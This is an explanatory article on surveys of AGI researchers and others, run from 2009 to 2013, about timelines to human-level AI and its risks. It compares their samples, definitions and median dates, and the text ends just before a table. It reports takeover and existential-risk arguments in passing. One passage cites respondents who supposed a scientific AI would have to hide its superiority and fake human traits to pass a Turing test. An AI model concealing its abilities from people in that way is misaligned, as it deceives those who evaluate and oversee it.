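# Surveys of AGI conference attendees on timelines and catastrophic risk, 2009 to 2013

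## The AGI conferences and the polls that came before

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad, roughly human-level ability across tasks. The term is also the name of a small research community and its conference series. Between 2009 and 2013, researchers and writers ran four surveys asking people at these conferences and closely related ones when human-level AI would arrive and whether it would be good or bad for humanity. The surveys ranged from 21 to 170 respondents. Few people had tried to put numbers on such opinions before. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote two of the surveys, drew on this work in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI.

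### What AGI meant around 2009

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, where AI got its name, rested on the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". Promises of human-level AI within a few decades followed, but by the 2000s most researchers were working on specific scientific and engineering problems. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) says that the original vision had become a "long-term guiding idea" for most of the field, and that only a "small minority" thought the moment had come to pursue it directly. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the published report of the first of the four surveys, was written by members of that minority. It likewise describes human-level AI as a core goal from the start that now took up a fraction of the field's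 effort.

The minority called everyone else's work "narrow AI", meaning programs that each do one job. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine account of the same survey, gives trading systems, video games and fraud detection as examples. An AGI would be something a person could talk to, as smart as a human or smarter, and the article offers the *Star Wars* robots C3PO and R2D2 as a first approximation.

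The AGI label covered several techniques, including neural networks, probabilistic systems, large hand-coded stores of knowledge, and combinations of these. Müller and Bostrom report that the vast majority of participants at AGI conferences did technical work. The community shared the conviction that AI research should return to general intelligence. People who attend a conference on building AGI probably already believe it can be built, and the survey results should be read with that in mind.

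The main organiser was Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who ran the software company Novamente. After a workshop near Washington in 2006, he and colleagues held the first full conference, AGI-08, in Memphis in March 2008. AGI-09 followed a year later in Arlington, Virginia, with Novamente among the sponsors.

The organisers of AGI-09 set aside 9 March 2009, after the main sessions, for *The Future of AI*, a workshop on how success in AGI would affect society. In the call for papers, they first asked whether a continuing fall in the cost of intellectual tasks would put all humans out of work or let robots keep them in idle luxury. They also asked whether machines that improve themselves, and so would soon pass the human level, could take control of society. They then suggested that if engineers can make machines smarter than people, they can surely make them morally better too, and asked whether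 people would then have a duty to obey them. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, gave a talk called "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All". The programme also listed a debate called "Artilect War or Utopia?" and a panel on "hard takeoff", a very fast jump from human-level to far superhuman AI. AGI-09 attendees had therefore encountered both the fears and the hopes about AGI before anyone surveyed them.

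### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom approached the same machines through the study of existential risk, which is the risk of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects (an existential catastrophe). He directed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre with a particular interest in such risk.

AI entered this subject through the idea of superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A machine of roughly human ability might design a better one, which might design a better one still, perhaps at an increasing pace. Writers on the subject call this an "intelligence explosion". Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review essay that shares its main title with Bostrom's book, summarizes Bostrom's case for alarm. On this account,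 human-level AI will very likely lead to superintelligence fairly soon, and superintelligence will very likely lead to something terrible, such as the extermination of all humans, unless its makers have met some very particular conditions. Even a 1 per cent chance that human-level AI is near would therefore deserve serious attention. This argument depends on how likely human-level AI is by a given date, and hardly anyone had collected such estimates.

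Goertzel accepts the first step, and agrees with Bostrom that the gap between human-level and radically superhuman AI would probably be years rather than decades. He disagrees with the second. He thinks the formal arguments show that very bad outcomes are possible, but that Bostrom and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky often discuss them informally as if they showed that such outcomes are likely. He also thinks the danger is specific to machines that maximise a reward, and that Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrongly extend it to AI in general.

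The two camps kept meeting anyway. In January 2011 the institute held its four-day Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford. It began with the philosophy of consciousness and turned to the future of machine intelligence on the third day, Sunday the 16th. That afternoon Bostrom spoke on the problem of controlling a superintelligence and Yudkowsky on why "Friendly AI" is not simple. Between their talks, Demis Hassabis, then a neuroscientist at University College London, spoke on how to build AGI by combining neuroscience with machine learning. The fourth day was a workshop on Bostrom's book manuscript, for which participants had to read about 125 pages in advance. In December 2012 the AGI conference took place in Oxford, alongside a companion meeting on the impacts and risks of AGI that Goertzel and Bostrom co-organised.

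Both camps had reasons for wanting opinions on record, and everyone who ran the surveys had a stake in the answers. The AGI researchers wanted a hearing. Baum and colleagues say they hoped to clarify whether human-level AI was a viable goal. Goertzel and colleagues warn that expert forecasts on this subject need "multiple grains of salt" but still urge their readers to take the prospect seriously. Müller and Bostrom saw that some people feared superintelligence within decades while others thought it was science fiction, and they wanted to find out how expert opinion was distributed. They did not expect the forecasts to be accurate, noting that predictions about AI tend to land about 25 years ahead no matter when one asks. James Barrat, a documentary film-maker who ran one of the four surveys with Goertzel, was writing a book on the dangers of AI.

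### Three earlier polls

The practice of polling AI researchers about the arrival of human-level machines was by then almost forty years old. In June 1972 ten men, most of them AI researchers, met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reports from the archives that the organiser, Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, gave them two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. Michie then put the same survey to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Michie (1973) wrote in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* that there was no objective basis for predicting the progress of machine intelligence, so for the time being one could only record samples of subjective opinion.

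Michie asked how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. Nobody chose 5 years, 1 chose 10, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50 and 25 chose more than 50. Müller and Bostrom print these figures as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they make much more sense as counts of people. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents. The median answer was 50 years, which Grace takes as evidence against the common claim that AI researchers have been promising human-level machines in twenty years ever since Dartmouth.

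Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Yet most respondents thought that success in machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy.

Powell criticizes the whole approach. The Serbelloni group named real dangers, including people's loss of control over systems too complex to understand, but treated them as forecasting questions and put off acting on them. Michie also had to consider his funding, because a government-backed review by the mathematician James Lighthill was about to recommend moving money away from his kind of research. Powell sees a parallel in current work on extreme AI risks that uses surveys about the future to justify its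 focus. This is a fair complaint about how people use polls, but it doesn't show whether the respondents meant what they said.

The second poll took place at AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College from 13 to 15 July 2006 to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth project. According to Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, it aimed to celebrate the original meeting, assess how far AI had come and project where it was going. Over the three days, participants answered multiple-choice questions with a wireless voting device. One question asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", an echo of the 1956 proposal. Müller and Bostrom later obtained the counts from the organisers. Of 123 votes, 50 (41%) went to "more than 50 years" and another 50 (41%) to "never".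 The rest were 14 votes for 26 to 50 years, three for 11 to 25 years and six for within ten years.

Accounts differ on who these voters were. Goertzel and colleagues describe a handpicked group of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI. Müller, who was there, remembers many prominent researchers, including all the surviving participants of 1956, but also graduate students funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, an entry in a research group's online catalogue of such polls, reports the AI-risk researcher Luke Muehlhauser's suggestion that many voters were probably students, and that some may have taken the question to include machine consciousness. The wording does seem to have mattered, since "every other aspect of human intelligence" is a very high bar. On the same day the organisers asked when scientists would understand the architecture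 of the brain well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought, and only 15 of 110 voters (14%) said never.

A year later the futurist Bruce Klein asked one question online, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" Roughly half of the 888 responses named a date before 2050. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* says that the responses came from "friends", but doesn't specify what kind. Klein was then working for Novamente and for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, so many respondents presumably already took the idea seriously.

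Goertzel and colleagues interpreted both the AI@50 and Klein polls as showing that significant numbers of informed people expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. That description fits Klein's respondents much better than those at AI@50. About half of Klein's respondents gave a date within the next 43 years, while 23 of the 123 at AI@50 gave one within the next 50. The polls had different respondents and asked different questions, and the published figures don't show which difference contributed more to the gap in answers.

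### Probability dates, medians and means

Michie, the Dartmouth organisers and Klein each asked for a single date or range, which is hard to interpret. Someone who answers "2050" may mean that human-level AI is almost certain by then, or that it is about as likely as not. According to AI Impacts, three of the four later surveys instead asked for the years by which respondents gave human-level AI, or something close to it, a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) asked for all three years in one question.

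A hypothetical respondent who answers 2025, 2045 and 2100 thinks there is a 10% chance that the machine will exist by 2025, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. Another who answers 2040, 2045 and 2050 has the same 50% date but is far more certain about the timing.

The surveyors summarised each group's answers with medians and means. Suppose that five people give 50% dates of 2030, 2035, 2045, 2055 and 2500. The median is the middle answer, 2045, and the mean is the sum divided by five, 2133. If the last person changes 2500 to 3000, the mean rises to 2233 but the median stays the same. Müller and Bostrom explain that the mean is always later than the median because nobody can name a date much earlier than the present, while a few people will name dates centuries away.

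An answer of "never" can't be included in a mean because it isn't a number, but it can be included in a median as an answer later than every year. Adding one such answer to the five above moves the median from 2045 to 2050, halfway between the two middle answers. A surveyor who leaves it out makes the group look a little more confident than it is.

The table lists the four surveys. Ted Goertzel, one of the authors of the first, is Ben Goertzel's father.

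| Survey | Date | Place | Authors | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 survey | March 2009 | Arlington, Virginia | Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel, Ted Goertzel | 21 |
| Winter Intelligence poll | 16 January 2011 | Oxford | Anders Sandberg, Nick Bostrom | 35 |
| AGI-11 survey | 2011, after the August conference | By email | James Barrat, Ben Goertzel | 60 |
| Müller–Bostrom survey | 2012–2013 | Online | Vincent Müller, Nick Bostrom | 170, of whom 72 from the 2012 AGI conferences |

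## Whom the four surveys asked, and in what words

The surveyors recruited their respondents in different ways and asked them about different kinds of machines, so a date from one survey isn't directly comparable with a date from another, even when both come from people who attend AGI conferences.

### Paper forms at AGI-09 and Winter Intelligence

At AGI-09, Baum and the two Goertzels collected answers on paper from 21 attendees, who did not answer anonymously. Müller and Bostrom list the response rate as unknown.

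Baum (2010), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, explains that the three of them adapted the questionnaire from earlier expert elicitations, in particular a climate science study that Morgan, Adams and Keith published in 2006 on aerosol forcing, the effect of airborne particles on the Earth's heat balance. In an expert elicitation, researchers question a small number of specialists about an uncertain quantity and record each person's answer as a set of probabilities. Unlike an opinion poll, which needs many respondents who resemble some larger population, an elicitation can work with a couple of dozen people who know the subject, because its purpose is to learn each person's range and the reasons behind it. It would therefore be unfair to treat the AGI-09 survey as a failed poll, and a mistake to read its medians as the opinion of the field.

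AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a set of standard questions plus follow-ups for each respondent. When asked about timing, each person gave a best estimate and then the dates for a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance. Nobody explicitly gave a 50% date, but later readers, including the Oxford surveyors, treat the best estimate as one. AI Impacts thinks this works for everybody except Participant 17, whose other dates don't fit that reading. A best estimate can differ from a 50% date. Someone might consider 2030 the single most likely year for a breakthrough and still think the odds of having it by then are only one in three, because the remaining probability is spread over a century.

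Eleven of the 21 were in academia: six PhD students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar. Three led research at independent AI organisations and three at information technology organisations. Two were researchers at large corporations, one was a senior administrator at a non-profit organisation, and one was a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research. Goertzel and colleagues call the group "leading specialists", which is generous because more than a quarter were students, but everyone in it had thought about AGI before. They also gave their names to a team that included the conference's main organiser, so a doctoral student might have hesitated to write that the enterprise was hopeless.

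In Oxford in January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom handed out a form headed "Informal poll on machine intelligence". They promised anonymity and asked eight questions, the last of which was whether IBM's Watson computer would win the television quiz *Jeopardy!* the following month. They got 35 forms back and put the response rate at about 41%, which implies that around 85 people could have answered.

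Eight of their 35 respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The other 13 came from business and from academic fields including neuroscience, literature and sustainable development. Fewer than a quarter therefore worked directly on AI, compared with 17 of the 21 at AGI-09. Still, they said they had thought about these issues before the conference, averaging 3.75 on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "major research focus". According to AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*, they were divided roughly evenly among the top three steps.

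Sandberg and Bostrom also tested whether people's fields predicted their answers about matters such as who would build the machine and how things would turn out, and found no significant differences. Some of the groups had only six or eight people, so the test would have missed anything but a very large difference, and the result is weak evidence that philosophers and AI researchers agreed. They add that some participants had come in groups and presumably held similar views, so the survey may have collected fewer independent opinions than responses. Sandberg (2011) wrote in a blog post, *When will we get our robot overlords?*, that a small study of a self-selected group "doesn't prove anything in particular".

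### Email surveys after the conferences

Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed their two questions after AGI-11. The organisers had counted more than 200 registrations, and the AGI Conference's *Announcement* (2011) called the meeting the "largest and most diverse" of the series so far. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that 60 people replied and that all of them answered both questions. If the email went to everyone who had registered, fewer than 30% replied.

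Mills does not break down the 60 respondents by occupation, so the AGI-11 survey has the least detailed respondent profile of the four. The conference had also changed since 2009. Foresight Institute's *Report on Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence published* quotes Goertzel's impression that there was less of a "wild-eyed maverick feel" and more of a sense of normal science. Anyone comparing AGI-09 with AGI-11 to see whether opinion moved is therefore comparing different gatherings as well as different questionnaires.

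Müller and Bostrom were by far the most careful in running their survey. They emailed each person a link that worked only for that person, then sent those who had not replied a reminder after ten days and another ten days later, with a note that it was the last. The personal links kept uninvited people out and let the surveyors see who had replied, although the invitation promised anonymous results. The Greek AI association (EETN) did not supply its members' individual addresses, so the request and reminders went to its mailing list instead.

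| Group | When asked | People on the list | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | November 2012 | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| AGI | About ten days after the December 2012 meeting | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| EETN | April 2013 | About 250 | 26 | 10% |
| TOP100 | May 2013 | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| All | | 549 | 170 | 31% |

The PT-AI group had attended Müller's October 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, and received the survey request more than a year later. Müller and Bostrom describe them as mostly theorists, often critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The list included about 15 people who had come for a workshop on philosophy and the web, some of whom did not respond. The AGI group had heard about the survey at their conference. EETN accepts only published researchers. For the TOP100 group, the surveyors took a list of the most cited AI authors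 from Microsoft Academic Search, removed those who had died and added names to bring the total back to 100. These people were senior, older than the average academic and often American.

Participants in the PT-AI and AGI conferences knew Müller and Bostrom as their hosts, while most people in the other two groups had probably never heard of them. The surveyors attributed the differences in response rate to this. Because of these differences, AGI conference participants gave 42% of the responses, though they made up 20% of the people on the lists.

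The TOP100 group received an invitation to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". The invitation also gave the full title of Bostrom's forthcoming book that would include the results, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Recipients therefore knew before they opened the form that one of the people surveying them saw dangers in superintelligence.

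Of the 170 responses, 107 came from computer scientists, 20 from philosophers, 14 from psychologists or cognitive scientists, and 29 from people in other fields. Respondents rated their own expertise on a scale from 0 to 9, averaging 6.26 for technical AI work and 5.85 for the survey's questions. Müller and Bostrom publish these figures only for all four groups combined.

The 170 responses may have come from fewer than 170 people, because several people belonged to more than one of the four groups. Müller and Bostrom thought that nobody would fill in the same questionnaire twice, so they sent each of these people a single invitation and counted any reply once for each group. For example, a philosopher who went to Thessaloniki in 2011 and to the AGI conference in Oxford in 2012 would have filled in one form, and her answers would appear in both the PT-AI and the AGI results. If ten people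 like her replied, the 170 responses came from 160 people, and those ten people's answers counted twice in the overall figures.

Müller and Bostrom don't give the actual number of forms. The results page on the PT-AI website describes the 170 as "total submissions", but the four group counts add up to 170, so if anyone was counted twice, there were fewer than 170 forms. Double counting doesn't affect the results within a single group, but it can affect the pooled medians. It also means that agreement between the PT-AI and AGI groups may not amount to two independent findings, since both groups may include some of the same answers.

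Some people were also involved in more than one survey. Müller and Bostrom mention "significant overlap" between the AGI-09 attendees and those who took the Winter Intelligence poll. Ted Goertzel, of the AGI-09 team, was among the respondents who left comments on the Müller–Bostrom questionnaire. The four surveys produced 286 responses in all, from an unknown but clearly smaller number of people.

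### The four milestones of AGI-09

Baum and colleagues asked about four achievements: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (a child of about nine), doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and reaching superhuman intelligence. They did not ask when human-level AI would arrive. In the Turing test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing, a machine converses with people in writing and passes if they take it for a human.

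This test comes in many versions, and the length of the conversation makes a large difference. According to AI Impacts, the surveyors verbally encouraged participants who asked about it to think of a one-hour test rather than a five-minute one, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute test by trickery. Participants who didn't ask presumably used whichever version they had in mind.

Answers about the Turing test also depend on who respondents imagine as the judges. One respondent wrote on the blog int4um in April 2010 that he had always assumed judges who understood psychiatry, brain function and AI well enough to expose a fake fairly quickly. He suspected that too many of his fellow attendees had been thinking of Eliza, the 1960s program that persuaded some people they were reading a doctor's words. His evidence was that 42% of the 21 respondents (nine people) expected a machine to pass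 the Turing test within ten to twenty years, while only 38% (eight people) expected third-grade ability in the same period. A difference of one person is too small to show what the others had in mind, but his account shows that at least one respondent was picturing a much harder test than ordinary small talk.

AI Impacts thinks the surveyors had ordinary social conversation in mind, and quotes their remark that, going by how humans develop, Nobel-level science ought to take much longer than holding a conversation. Many respondents disagreed. All of them expected superhuman intelligence to come last or at the same time as another milestone, which is close to true by definition. They did not agree on the order of the other three milestones, though by the group medians the third-grade exam came first, the Turing test second and Nobel-quality science third.

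The respondents who expected AI to produce Nobel-quality science before passing the Turing test argued that a machine clever enough for such science would still have to hide its superiority to pass as human. One said it would need to "fake a lot of human idiosyncrasies", such as irrationality and emotion. The blogger, whom Goertzel and colleagues quote without naming, added that human minds get bored, wander off and think about sex. He thought a scientific machine would need none of these traits and that they would probably get in the way of its work.

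Another respondent's reason for putting the third-grade exam first was that advances in language processing might be enough to pass it without producing anything as intelligent as a third-grade child.

Much of the dispute over the order of the milestones seems to be about the tests, so Goertzel and colleagues are being charitable when they take the spread of orderings as a sign of a "rich, multidimensional understanding of intelligence". The argument for a late Turing test depends on a long interrogation by a suspicious judge, and the argument for an early third-grade exam depends on the exam being a poor measure of what a child can do. Two people who agreed completely about the future of the technology could still put the milestones in opposite orders because one imagined a five-minute chat and the other an hour with an expert.

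In the Winter Intelligence poll, Sandberg and Bostrom asked respondents to name any milestone after which they would expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. More than a third of the two dozen answers involved animals, such as a machine with the intelligence of a mouse or a rat, or a whole brain emulation (a software copy of a brain detailed enough to behave like the original) of a dog or a monkey. Others named a machine that won an Oxford Union-style debate, or a world-beating chess program that an AI had written. One respondent thought the milestone had already passed. Another expected adult-level AI within five years of a machine that matched a child of seven or eight. This is close to the third-grade milestone from AGI-09, but the respondent meant a machine as intelligent as the child, while the AGI-09 question could also cover a machine that only did as well in an exam.

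### Three definitions of the target

For their main date question, Sandberg and Bostrom used a single target, human-level machine intelligence, which they defined on their form as one that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that require scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

Müller and Bostrom instead asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They defined it by what the machine does because, they explain, "human-level intelligence" is hard to pin down and makes some people unwilling to answer. They also wanted a new term, because established ones such as "artificial general intelligence", "singularity" and even "artificial intelligence" would link the survey to particular groups or opinions. They only partly succeeded.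 They called the questionnaire "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence", and Sandberg and Bostrom had already used HLMI in their survey to mean human-level machine intelligence, so the abbreviation refers to a different target in each survey.

Müller and Bostrom admit that they should have said what they meant by "most". It could mean most of the professions on a list, or the professions in which most people work. One expert wrote to them that he or she could not say what a "typical human" was. The phrase is odd, because a typical human can't do surgery, so a machine that can't do it either would match one. The surveyors surely meant a typical member of the profession, but they didn't write that.

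*Questionnaire Experts Comments*, on the survey's website, records further difficulties that respondents raised. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer pointed out that new professions appear all the time and that the whole range of jobs will have changed by the time such a machine exists. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objected that the questions seemed to compare the machine with a person who has no tools. An anonymous respondent asked whether the machine had to be taught a profession, as a human is, or whether a system built specifically for that profession would count. If such a system did count, the respondent thought the target might already have been reached.

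J. Mark Bishop, who doubts that any algorithm can achieve general understanding, wrote that one might well expect machines to match people in several narrowly specified professions and still deny that they could do so across most professions simultaneously. He took the definition to require the latter, so he thought the only possible answer to the date question was "never". Another respondent, who also accepted that machines could do well at narrow jobs, leaned towards "perhaps already" based on the same definition.

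In their AGI-11 survey, Barrat and Goertzel did not define AGI but asked when it "(however I define it)" would be "effectively implemented". Respondents chose from before 2030, 2030 to 2049, 2050 to 2099, after 2100, and never. This avoids arguments over wording, and nobody has to answer a question about a machine they consider irrelevant, but each of the 60 respondents may have used a different definition. Mills notes that many respondents used the comment box to complain about the structure of the survey and suggest other options.

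A hypothetical system shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose a company's servers run a system made of several hundred separate programs. Together, the programs keep accounts, draft contracts, translate, read X-rays and plan deliveries, doing each job about as well as an ordinary practitioner. The system has no body and has never had an original scientific idea, and anyone who chatted with it for an hour would realise it was a machine.

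This system would pass the third-grade exam among the AGI-09 milestones but would not produce Nobel-quality science. It might barely pass a five-minute Turing test but would fail a one-hour one. It clearly isn't human-level by the Winter Intelligence definition, because it lacks scientific creativity and social skill. It might be HLMI by the Müller–Bostrom definition, depending on whether one counts professions or workers. It qualifies if most professions are desk jobs of the kind it does, but not if one counts workers and many of them drive, cook, build or look after children. One anonymous respondent to the Müller–Bostrom survey anticipated this problem, writing that a combination of narrow AI techniques could conceivably meet the definition without being generally intelligent.

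Müller and Bostrom say that HLMI very likely implies the ability to pass a classic Turing test, so they would probably doubt that the imaginary system is possible. So many professions involve dealing with people that a machine able to do most professions should be able to hold a conversation. This seems right for nursing and teaching, but less obviously so for accounting and translation.

At AGI-11, whether the system counted as AGI would depend entirely on the respondent. Someone who defines AGI by the work it can do might accept it. The AGI researcher Pei Wang presumably would not. In his comment on the Müller–Bostrom questionnaire, he wrote that intelligence lies in general principles, such as adaptation, not in the ability to solve particular problems, and that a real AGI therefore need not match human performance in most professions. On his view, AGI could exist for years without HLMI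 having arrived.

If the system also had scientific imagination and enough social ease to talk all day without arousing suspicion, but still had no body, it would meet the Winter Intelligence definition, which covers only cognitive tasks. It might not qualify as HLMI, though, if manual work counts. Caspar Bowden, another respondent, wondered whether the phrase "most human professions" presupposed android robots, since an AI without a body could be a run-of-the-mill lawyer but never a tennis player. Each of the two Oxford definitions therefore admits a machine that the other could exclude, so no general rule determines which date should be earlier. Müller and Bostrom call the two date questions "quite similar", which is fair as a description of their format, but the questions describe different machines.

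### What respondents had to assume

Both Oxford surveys asked for dates on the condition that progress continues. Sandberg and Bostrom asked for dates "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress", and Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Without these assumptions, the same people might have given later dates.

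Suppose a respondent sees a 50% chance of the machine by 2050 if nothing terrible happens, and a 20% chance that a catastrophe stops all such research well before then. The overall chance that the machine exists by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The respondent would give 2050 as the 50% date on the form, but the date by which they think the machine has an even chance of existing is some years later. This gap is negligible for people who consider catastrophes very unlikely, but some respondents at the Future of Humanity Institute's own conference may have considered them quite likely.

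The two clauses also cover different events. A war that ruined the universities of several countries would be a major disruption of science but perhaps not a global catastrophe that halts progress. Under either clause, it is unclear whether a legal ban on AI research or a long collapse in funding would count. Barrat and Goertzel did not include such an assumption in the AGI-11 question, so their respondents had to decide whether to allow for disasters.

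Baum and colleagues asked AGI-09 attendees for dates under existing levels of funding, and again on the assumption that AGI research received $100 billion a year. The blogger from AGI-09 found the sum "a little rich", but took it as a way of asking how fast things would go if money were virtually no obstacle. AI Impacts notes that, because of a typing error, the figure was sometimes $1 billion. Since the two sums differ a hundredfold, it is hard to treat the answers as replies to a single question.

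Müller and Bostrom's last two questions made a stronger assumption, that HLMI would exist at some point. Respondents gave the chance that machine intelligence would "greatly surpass" human performance in most professions within two years and within thirty years of that point, and the chances of good and bad effects on humanity. Tom Ziemke commented that this forced non-believers to assume what they doubted, and that the answers would be hard to interpret. People can say what would follow from something they consider impossible, but Bishop wrote that his doubts required him to answer "zero" to the question about superintelligence. He meant that there would be no HLMI, whereas a zero there should mean that HLMI, once it existed, would not lead to superintelligence within thirty years.

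## When respondents expected human-level AI

People at the AGI conferences mostly thought human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by about 2040. At AGI-09, the median 50% date for passing the Turing test was 2040. Attendees of the 2012 conferences gave the same median date for HLMI, and the median answer at AGI-11 fell between 2030 and 2049. The median among Winter Intelligence participants was later, at 2050. The table shows the median dates from all four surveys.

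| Survey or group | Target | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 | Third-grade exam | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| AGI-09 | Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AGI-09 | Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Winter Intelligence | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| AGI-11 | AGI, however the respondent defines it | Not asked | 2030–2049 (band with the middle answer) | Not asked |
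| Müller–Bostrom: AGI | HLMI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Müller–Bostrom: PT-AI | HLMI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Müller–Bostrom: EETN | HLMI | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Müller–Bostrom: TOP100 | HLMI | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Müller–Bostrom: all | HLMI | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

### The AGI conferences from 2009 to 2012

The AGI-09 dates in the table are those Sandberg and Bostrom listed alongside their own results. All three milestones have the same 10% date, 2020, eleven years after the survey. The 50% dates differ, with the school exam and Nobel-quality science fifteen years apart. With 21 respondents, the median is the eleventh answer in order, so one or two people could account for the five-year gap between the Turing test and Nobel-quality science.

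Sandberg and Bostrom give no medians for the fourth milestone, superhuman intelligence, but Goertzel and colleagues published a chart of best guesses that allows a rough count. One blogger read it as showing that 15 of the 21 respondents expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s, while 11 expected superhuman intelligence by then and nine answered "never". According to destinyland's post on the technology site Slashdot, *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, five of those 11 expected it within 20 years.

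If these counts are right, the median respondent expected superhuman AI before 2050. But if two of the eleven had answered "never" instead, the median would have been "never". The median is a very poor summary of a group this divided, and Baum and colleagues report that their experts "strongly disagree" about timing. Goertzel and colleagues point out that even the most pessimistic experts gave at least a 10% chance to some of the milestones within a few decades, but this is a low bar because the third-grade exam counts as a milestone.

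The AGI-11 respondents chose a time band. The exact shares appear in Wait But Why's *Artificial Intelligence Revolution 2* (2015), a long popular blog post that credits them to Barrat:

| When AGI will be implemented | Share of respondents | Implied number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 42% | 25 |
| 2030–2049 | 25% | 15 |
| 2050–2099 | 20% | 12 |
| After 2100 | 10% | 6 |
| Never | 2% | 1 |

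The shares add up to 99%, and rounding doesn't explain the missing point. With 60 respondents, the shares can only correspond to the counts in the right-hand column, which total 59, although Mills reports that nobody skipped the question. Either one answer is missing or one share is slightly off. The median is in the second band either way, because 25 people said before 2030 and another 15 said before 2050. If those 15 answers were evenly spread across the band, the median would be about 2037.

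The AGI-11 figures look close to the 2040 of the other two AGI surveys, but they aren't directly comparable, because AGI-11 respondents chose a band of years instead of giving a 50% date. A respondent might give AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2030, 25% between 2030 and 2049, 25% in the second half of the century and 20% after that or never. She might well tick "before 2030" because it is the likeliest band, even though her 50% date is about 2046. If many people answered like this, the AGI-11 figures make the group look more optimistic than it was.

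With that caveat, the AGI community's central date hardly moved in these years. It was 31 years away in March 2009 and 28 in December 2012. These figures don't establish that opinion was stable, because the three surveys asked about different kinds of machine and an unknown number of people probably answered more than one survey. The surveys could not have detected a real shift of five years in either direction.

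### Agreement about the early dates, disagreement about the late ones

For the Winter Intelligence poll, Sandberg and Bostrom report the earliest and latest dates at each level, and the quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers.

| Winter Intelligence poll | Earliest | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% date | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
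| 50% date | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% date | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

The middle half of the answers for the 10% date fall between 2020 and 2030. The middle half spans 40 years for the 50% date and 150 years for the 90% date. So participants had similar views about when human-level AI might first be possible, but disagreed much more about when it would be very likely to exist. Part of this difference comes from the question itself, because a 10% date can't be earlier than the present and few people who take the subject seriously would put it centuries away, while a 90% date has no such limit.

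The groups in the Müller–Bostrom survey also differ more in their late dates than in their early ones. Their median 10% dates all fall between 2020 and 2024, while their median 90% dates run from 2065 to 2093. The Greek AI association has both the earliest 10% date of the four groups and the latest 90% date, so its members were less certain than the AGI group, and it makes little sense to call them more or less optimistic. AI Impacts finds that the median 10% dates in the other surveys that asked for one also fall in the 2020s or 2030s.

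Participants at the two meetings that Goertzel's and Bostrom's circles attended differed most on when human-level AI would be 90% likely. Müller and Bostrom call the Winter Intelligence participants "a bit more guarded" than those at AGI-09, which is fair for the 50% dates but understates the difference at 90%. About three quarters of the Winter Intelligence participants who gave a 90% date put it at 2100 or later, while half of the AGI group surveyed two years later put it at 2065 or earlier. The median 50% and 90% dates were 25 years apart for the AGI group and a century apart for the Winter Intelligence participants.

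The three median dates for the AGI group, 2022, 2040 and 2065, may not have been given by any one participant. Suppose that Anna answers 2020, 2060 and 2070, Ben answers 2025, 2030 and 2200, and Carla answers 2040, 2045 and 2050. The medians are then 2025, 2045 and 2070, and each comes from a different person.

### Why the AGI group's mean is 33 years after its median

Müller and Bostrom also published means and standard deviations. The standard deviation, shown in brackets in this table, measures how far answers lie from the mean and gives extra weight to the most distant ones.

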